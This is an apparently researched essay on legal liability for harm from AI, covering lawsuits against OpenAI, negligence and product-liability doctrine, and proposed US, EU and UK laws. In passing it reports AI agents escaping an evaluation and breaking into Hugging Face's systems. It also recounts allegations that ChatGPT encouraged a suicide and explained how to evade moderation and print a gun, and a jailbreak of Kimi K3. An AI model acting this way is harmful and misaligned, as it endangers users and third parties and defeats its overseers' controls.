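In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide that April, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the model's launch forward to beat Google by a day, cutting planned safety evaluation from months to one week. According to the complaint, Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing.

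In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI pleads that it took care: it tested the model thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, the model passed, and it built in safeguards and kept updating them. It also says that Adam had an existing mental illness, which bears on causation. Although the family also claims under strict product liability, both sides are arguing about what OpenAI did, partly because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages even when a claimant does not need it to win.

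Families continue to sue. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

### Harm from models that nobody sold

Even if every court followed *Garcia*, product liability would probably not cover the Hugging Face incident, because it applies only to products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially, and OpenAI was running its models internally. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap when someone steals a poorly guarded model and when a developer publishes a model without a commercial motive.

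Negligence can fill these gaps. In 2001, anthrax sent through the mail killed Robert Stevens in Florida. His widow alleged that it came from a government laboratory with inadequate security. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. A developer storing a dangerous model could owe a similar duty, even if it never offered the model for sale.

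Courts could instead extend product liability to cover internal use and free releases, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Product liability applies to every seller in the chain of distribution. If it no longer required a commercial motive, a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app could be liable for the model's defects alongside its developer.

### When a company detects a dangerous user

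Duty is hardest to establish when a company's monitoring identifies a dangerous user and the company warns nobody. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before taking her own life. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it.

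Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in September, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia also sued on 21 September, seeking money for a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles such conversations. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended contacting the police (Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026)).

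The claimants' closest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the victim or calling the police.

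The duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient, and California's courts have kept it narrow. In 1980 the state's supreme court rejected a claim against a county that had released a violent teenager who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood. He killed a child within a day of his release, but he had not named a victim, so the county had no specific person to warn.

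OpenAI denies having a therapist's duty to warn. It began asking the court to dismiss the victims' suits in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), and more of its argument became public on 7 December. The comparison with therapists is partly apt, because people confide in ChatGPT and OpenAI considered this user dangerous enough to ban. But OpenAI was not treating her, and many people who write about shootings will never hurt anyone, so a broad duty to report them would expose many harmless users to the police. Under the 1980 ruling, much would depend on whether her conversations pointed to particular people.

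The claimants also accuse OpenAI of aiding the attack, an argument that does not depend on *Tarasoff*. IT之家 cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. If that is true, OpenAI's service helped create the danger, so the company did more than fail to rescue strangers.

OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). These figures are a stronger defence against a charge of general carelessness than against a charge that particular replies helped her. They may also raise the question of how she kept using ChatGPT after the ban, since OpenAI cites her complaints about newer versions from the autumn.

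In a separate Florida case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its staff had discussed calling the police. A duty that depended only on actual knowledge would reward companies for not monitoring their users, much as Article 28's civilian standard can reward executives for not testing. But *Tarasoff* also covers what a therapist should have known.

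### Would the missing precaution have helped?

As well as proving that the developer was careless, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken care. The Tumbler Ridge claimants would have to show that a warning in June 2025 would have led the police to take action that prevented the attack almost eight months later.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that this requirement makes negligence a poor remedy for harm from AI. Suppose a model gives a user dangerous medical advice, and she proves that the developer carelessly skipped a round of tests. She must still prove that the tests would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix the model or withhold it, which she may be unable to do because models are so opaque. If an expert put the chance that the tests would have prevented the harm at 40 per cent, she would lose, because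 the ordinary standard of proof requires more than 50 per cent. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Courts also made it easier for asbestos victims to sue when they could not prove whose fibres had caused their cancer.

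His best example for AI is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A naval hospital's error led a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was difficult to show that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had made her ill. The appeals court reasoned that giving an overdose is careless because it raises the risk of harmful side effects, so when such harm follows, a court may infer that the overdose caused it. Similarly, if skipping safety tests is careless because it raises the risk of dangerous advice, and such advice injures someone, a jury could infer that the missing tests caused the injury.

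In another case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court made the shipowner pay in full, even though the sailor might already have been dead. Ramakrishnan observes that judges are most willing to find causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

These cases show that Weil overstates the obstacle, but they do not remove it. They allow judges to help a claimant but do not require it, so she cannot count on that help when deciding whether to sue. The inference is also more convincing for some precautions than for others. If OpenAI had stopped its evaluation after the alert of 27 June, its agents could hardly have attacked Hugging Face through that evaluation in July. It is much harder to say whether different training would have prevented the attack. Under strict liability, a claimant would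 not have to answer this question, but she would still have to link the model to the injury. That could be difficult after a suicide if the victim was already ill.

Weil also argues that negligence law cannot deal with harmful behaviour that no known precaution would prevent, because a court could not name anything the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have chosen not to release the model. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket on a ground creates a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Pennsylvania's Supreme Court likewise held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

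Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself against a claim about dangerously misaligned behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. This defence might even lead to punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, because the developer would be admitting that it released a model it could not control. He is right that the law allows a jury to decide that releasing a model was wrongful, but a jury would find it harder to weigh the benefits and dangers of a model with thousands of uses than those of a drug.

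### The behavioural malfunction rule

In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man struck by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall from windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI. If a model malfunctions in a clear and serious way, the claimant could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He suggests two definitions of malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers seriously harmful behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. Encouraging a user to kill himself would meet both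 definitions. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care.

The proposal would help claimants who cannot find an expert. Developers know far more about their models than almost anyone else, and many independent specialists used to work for them, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to test models. Even under the stronger version, a developer could win by showing that its testing and safeguards were reasonable. Liability would therefore still depend on a breach of duty, although the system's act would serve as the first evidence of one.

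One objection is that claimants would have less reason to look for evidence about how a company makes decisions. Such evidence can damage the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan considers it unfair to impose extra costs on injured people for the public's benefit. He adds that the Raines and others have made detailed allegations about OpenAI's conduct anyway, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring higher damages.

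A harder question is whether a model's bad behaviour implies that its developer was careless. Barrels seldom fall from well-run warehouses, but frontier models may misbehave even when their developers follow the best available methods. Ramakrishnan would say that the developer either missed a serious risk that some precaution would have revealed or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. This argument is persuasive when a chatbot encourages suicide, because developers already test for that danger, but it is less persuasive for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. For such failures, the weaker version of the rule is safer, because jurors could still decline to infer carelessness.

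The rule would apply easily to OpenAI's agents, since a person who broke into Hugging Face's systems as they did would probably be committing a crime. Hugging Face could then reach a jury on carelessness without relying on the June alert. It would still face the problem Intel had in proving damage.

### The English view

England has few rulings on harm from AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers unintended harm. The statement, which does not bind the courts, concludes that judges can adapt existing law to AI, mainly through contracts between the parties and otherwise through negligence.

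A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that, in the panel's view, the developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors radiologists would struggle to notice. The panel considers the developer of a general-purpose model unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because people can use such a model for almost anything. That reasoning would give OpenAI little protection in a case like the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI itself chose how to use the models.

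The panel thinks a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm. It expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer to a knife maker. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because someone misusing an AI model could do far more damage than someone with a knife.

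Strict liability is narrower in England than it may become in America. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a car, so a chatbot would fall outside it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced in 2025 that it would review how the Act treats software.

On causation, the panel reaches conclusions similar to Ramakrishnan's. If a developer failed to keep records that would have shown what went wrong, a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour. Experts could also rerun a system with different safeguards to see whether the harm would still occur. The panel points to *Fairchild* (2002) as a last resort. In that case, workers developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos was responsible, so the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer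 had materially increased the risk. English courts have not extended that exception beyond personal injury, so it would do little to help a company whose only loss was the cost of recovering from a hack.

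## Which approach do AI laws and bills take?

American states have so far chosen duty-based laws for frontier AI (the most capable models). Under these laws, a state can fine a developer that fails to publish its safety plans or report incidents, even if its models have harmed no one. Most proposals to make developers pay for harm their systems cause are still bills or drafts, and some would excuse a developer that was careful.

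### Duties that apply before any harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also follow that framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

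SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, but it risks a fine if it promises more than it delivers. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promises vague. The fine is also small, at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the main duties begin to apply.

SB 53's reporting duty leaves out many near misses, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

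New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's.

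Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, which the public usually cannot do.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a stronger duty, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for later breaches. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first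 penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

A similar duty has since reappeared in Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, stays close to the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would require a yearly review of the framework, a public report with each new model and confidential reports on catastrophic risks. The confidential reports would cover models that a developer uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging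 Face.

### The White House prefers promises and lawsuits

On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, including "layers of controls and audits". President Donald Trump called them "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The commitments are voluntary, so nobody can sue a company simply for breaking them.

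A company that advertises a promise and then breaks it can still face legal consequences. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could support civil cases against AI companies. California's suit against OpenAI already alleges deception about safety. A company that advertised audits under the accord but never carried them out would risk a similar claim.

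The administration has otherwise resisted new rules and pointed to existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, the task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face consequences, but Eastland notes that it did not say what those would be.

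Bessent's words suggest act-based liability, but the existing law he relies on is mostly negligence law and product liability rules that often depend on whether the defendant took enough care. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told an AI agent to break in. Legal experts therefore doubt that current law can do what the administration expects.

The White House has also opposed some kinds of liability. Its 2026 national AI framework would protect developers when a third party misuses their tools, and advises Congress to avoid open-ended rules that could generate excessive lawsuits, according to The Fulcrum's summary. This is compatible with Bessent's position if developers answer for what their systems do unprompted but not for what criminals do with them. That distinction would be difficult to apply when an agent exceeds a criminal's instructions.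 The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

### How strict is the AI LEAD Act?

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to apply product liability law to AI nationwide. The bill would settle the dispute in cases such as *Garcia* over whether software is a product. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for liability under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. It notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which would rarely help AI claimants anyway.

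Two of the four routes explicitly require carelessness, and care affects at least some of the others. The bill's text on congress.wiki requires anyone who alleges a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This proof is not required if the design was manifestly unreasonable. A developer that chose the safest practical design would therefore usually defeat such a claim.

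This is harder for claimants than California's risk-utility test, under which the company must justify its design. It may be especially hard with AI because, while an engineer can describe a safer petrol tank, perhaps no one could describe a training method that would have stopped a chatbot from encouraging self-harm without making it less useful. Claimants would do better to identify a missing safeguard, such as a monitor that ends dangerous conversations. They might also be able to rely on state law, because the bill would let states keep stronger protections.

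The procedural rules favour victims more clearly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue. They would have four years from when the claimant discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The Act would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even one about earlier harm. Developers could not use contracts to waive these rights or unreasonably limit their liability.

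A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. It would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, although it could then try to recover the money from that developer.

The bill would give Hugging Face little help, because a design claim concerns the product at the time of its "sale or distribution", and OpenAI was running its models internally.

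### Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by agents

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a separate proposal on hacking by AI agents. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

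Liability could be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy says executives could go to prison. The federal and state attorneys general could also bring cases over attempts and conspiracies.

Hawley presents the bill as making companies responsible for their products, but a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. The bill thus combines the two approaches, as Slabe's proposed offence does. Under Slabe's offence, the company must prove that it took precautions, but under this bill the lack of safeguards seems to be part of the wrong, so a prosecutor would normally have to prove it.

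The mental standard is lower than Hawley's description suggests. He has spoken of "reckless" design. A reckless company knows of a danger and accepts it, but the standard also covers a company that should have known of the danger and never noticed it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies the same low standard to military commanders, partly because they control armed people under discipline. Senators who want prison sentences for executives would need a comparable justification, or they could keep the lower standard for civil claims and require recklessness for crimes.

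OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents were able to hack, since it was measuring that ability when they escaped. A case against it would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, so the alert of 27 June and the decision to resume testing in July would again be central.

Ohm would go further than the bill in some cases. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury.

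### Proposals for strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, is closer to strict liability. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties have the most to gain from such a rule because they have no contract with the developer and no access to its test results.

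The SAFE AI Act would combine liability for a system's conduct with duties that apply before any harm occurs. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release, and companies would face civil penalties for violations.

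Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer would then lose its most natural defence, that nobody at the company wanted the harm. As described, the clause fits the attack on Hugging Face better than any product liability rule does, because it does not depend on a sale. But unintended harm can still result from carelessness, so the clause would impose strict liability only if a developer remained liable even after proving that it took care.

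Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. Two rival bills, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's would require approval before any advanced model is released. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, unlike the draft that senators were negotiating in September.

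The strictest text is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would then be liable for catastrophic harm without regard to "fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", and could not escape liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

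The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or add up across all of a developer's models over 12 months. So 100 separate deaths caused by a company's models in a year would qualify, even if no single incident attracted attention.

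Any such threshold produces arbitrary results near the line. If a developer's models killed 99 people, each family would have to rely on ordinary law and perhaps prove carelessness, but if the models killed 100, no family would have to. The property threshold would also exclude the known losses from the Hugging Face attack.

Victims could sue individually or as a group, and a state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure. These penalties fit awkwardly with strict liability because the section that creates the liability doesn't prohibit any conduct, so a developer that did everything right could owe a penalty as well as compensation. Compensation can be justified because the developer created the risk, but a penalty suggests that it broke a rule.

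The Future of Life Institute defends its proposal mainly by arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few laboratories, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that cannot test or repair the underlying model. The ARCH Act would exempt independent deployers from the liability it creates, and developers could not enforce those contracts to shift that liability. The evidence problem alone would not require strict liability, because a legislature could instead make developers prove they took care. Strict liability makes more sense if even a careful developer cannot remove the danger, as the bill's findings assert.

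The institute has also written a milder model bill that would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The bill would exclude developers whose model a third party had substantially altered. A legislature unwilling to declare AI abnormally dangerous could adopt this bill instead.

### AB 316 and Weil's case for reform

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make liability strict. LASST cites this law against OpenAI.

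Under this ban on blaming the machine, a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that it took ordinary care, according to the website Humanoid Liability. OpenAI, for example, could not argue that its agents, rather than the company, were responsible for entering Hugging Face's systems, but it could argue that a careful developer would not have foreseen the attack. The ARCH Act contains a similar ban, but uses it to support a rule under which foreseeability usually does not matter.

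*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In a 2024 paper, he recommended strict liability for the most dangerous AI activities, wider use of punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

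His complaint about current law is correct for some crimes that require intent, but too broad as a description of tort law. An agent's developer may be liable for negligence even if no one committed a crime. AB 316 would not close the gap in criminal law either, because removing a defence does not establish the guilty mind those crimes require.

### Europe: a stricter product law and an abandoned fault rule

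The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sued over AI under national fault-based rules. A claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant broke a duty of care. If the AI's output had caused the damage, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced that output, the court could have presumed that the breach had influenced it. The defendant could then have tried to disprove this.

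This would have lowered the obstacle that Weil emphasises. In his example of the skipped tests, the user would have had to show that the developer was at fault, that this likely influenced the advice, and that she was injured. The developer would then have had to explain why the tests would have made no difference. The directive would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

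The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The second presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, except that he would use the malfunction as evidence of carelessness.

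The directive is stricter than the AI LEAD Act, but a manufacturer can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers may argue that no available test would have exposed a new kind of misbehaviour. Member states may remove the defence. A separate defence covers defects that probably arose only after the product went on the market, but not those that result from the manufacturer's failure to supply a necessary safety update. This exception gives developers a reason to keep correcting a model after its release.

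Only individuals can claim under the directive, for losses such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data. A company whose servers an AI agent had entered would need to claim under another law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity.

The gap has prompted new calls for legislation. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, argue that recent incidents show people and businesses are not fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, answers that the AI Act already deals adequately with the risks from autonomous agents.

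The AI Act is duty-based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than under the American state laws. But fines go to public funds, so the complaint that victims lack protection still applies. The Commission has begun by asking several companies for information about their safety practices.

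### Britain's proposed chatbot offence

In Britain, the House of Lords approved amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill on 18 March 2026 that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. When the user is a child, the offence would also cover pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Offenders could face up to five years in prison.

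Liability under the proposed UK chatbot amendments would depend on what a chatbot produces, but the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess the risks and deal with identifiable ones before releasing it. This makes the proposal more duty-based than its title suggests. In June, RPC wrote that it still expected the government to oppose the amendments in the House of Commons and saw no immediate risk to developers. The government prefers to extend the Online Safety Act, which regulates internet services, to AI.

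### Would these rules stop useful or open models?

Critics argue that the American bills would slow innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At the Senate hearing on rogue agents, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China.

The AI LEAD Act's sponsors reply that it would hold companies accountable for their choices without stopping them from innovating, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A liability rule does leave companies freer to choose their methods than a licensing system such as Schiff's, but a company may still withhold a useful model if it fears large or unpredictable awards. The ARCH Act limits that danger by covering only catastrophic harm and the largest training runs, so a start-up building on someone else's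 model would owe nothing under it.

The argument about China is weaker against liability than against a ban on development. A Chinese developer that harms Americans could face the same claims in an American court, although collecting the money might be impossible. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits. If a claimant still could not reach the developer, the American business that deployed the model would be liable instead. That rule would encourage businesses to choose developers that can pay. It would also put liability on businesses that may be unable to test a model properly, a practice the Future of Life Institute wants to end.

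Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a harder problem because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw the copies, and users can remove the built-in safeguards. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen cyber defence and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks open models are more likely to do the opposite. Mindgard, a British security company, reportedly got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

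Strict liability would affect developers of open models most, because they would pay for the acts of strangers they could not stop. Their defenders can fairly add that most of an open model's benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing. But the developer alone decides whether to release the weights, knowing that it will then lose control of the model, and exempting it would reward companies for giving dangerous models away.

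A compromise clause in the ARCH Act would make a developer that releases a model's weights liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release. The foreseeability condition may protect developers less than it seems to, because removing safeguards is already a familiar kind of misuse. The five-year limit is more useful to them because it lets them estimate when their exposure will end. But it is unclear whether this clause replaces the bill's general rule, which has no such limits, or adds to it. If it replaces that rule, a developer that releases a model's weights would face narrower liability than one that keeps the same model under its control.

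Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, a court would have to decide whether safeguards that users can remove are reasonable for a model capable of serious hacking. If they are not, keeping the weights private might be the only reasonable safeguard, and the bill could in effect ban the release of some open models.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Status | Trigger | Does care excuse? | Penalty or remedy | Who may sue |
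|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Breach of a publishing, reporting or framework duty | No general excuse | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No general excuse | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to SB 53, or a missing audit | No general excuse | Civil penalties | Attorney general |
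| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Breach of a safety duty; harm or imminent threat for the largest penalties | Largely | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Attorney general |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | None in law | Not applicable | None of its own | Nobody |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Harm from a careless design or warning, broken warranty or dangerous defect | Often | Civil liability | Victims; federal and state attorneys general |
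| Hawley–Murphy bill | Announced October 2026 | Hacking by an AI agent | Yes, for developers with reasonable safeguards | Criminal and civil liability | Federal and state attorneys general |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Harm to third parties | No | Damages | People harmed |
| SAFE AI Act, liability clause | Discussion draft, December 2026 | A model's unintended action against a third party | Depends on the final wording | Civil liability | Probably the third party |
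| ARCH Act | Model bill for states | Catastrophic harm | No | Damages; penalties of up to $5 million, uncapped for infrastructure | Victims; state attorney general |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | None of its own; bars the autonomy defence | Yes, where the underlying claim allows it | As in the underlying claim | As in the underlying claim |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Damage from an AI output linked to fault | Yes | Damages | People harmed |
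| EU Product Liability Directive | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Damage from a defective product | No, but an undiscoverable defect usually does | Compensation | Individuals |
| UK chatbot amendments | Approved by the Lords in March 2026; government opposition expected | Supplying or developing a chatbot that produces listed content | Probably, if the company dealt with identifiable risks | Fines; up to five years in prison | Prosecutors |

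## Which rule leads a developer to take enough care?

Some proposals before legislators would make AI developers pay for harm however careful they had been (strict liability), and others would excuse developers that took reasonable care (negligence). Economists have compared these two kinds of rule since the 1970s. In their simplest model, both lead a company to take the same precautions. The two rules have different effects once the model includes how much of a risky activity the company does, how much other people gain from it, whether the company can pay for the harm, and how accurately courts judge its care.

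### Why both rules can produce the right amount of care

Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model, much of which he developed himself as a professor of law and economics at Harvard. A company might cause an accident that does harm H to a stranger. It spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Society bears the cost of the care and the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. The best level of care, x*, makes the total of the two as small as possible:

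x + p(x)H

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a firm whose rock blasting causes expected harm of $20,000 without a safety barrier. A barrier costs $1,000 and reduces the expected harm to $15,000, so the firm should build it. If a second barrier would cost another $1,000 and reduce the expected harm by only $500, the firm should not build it.

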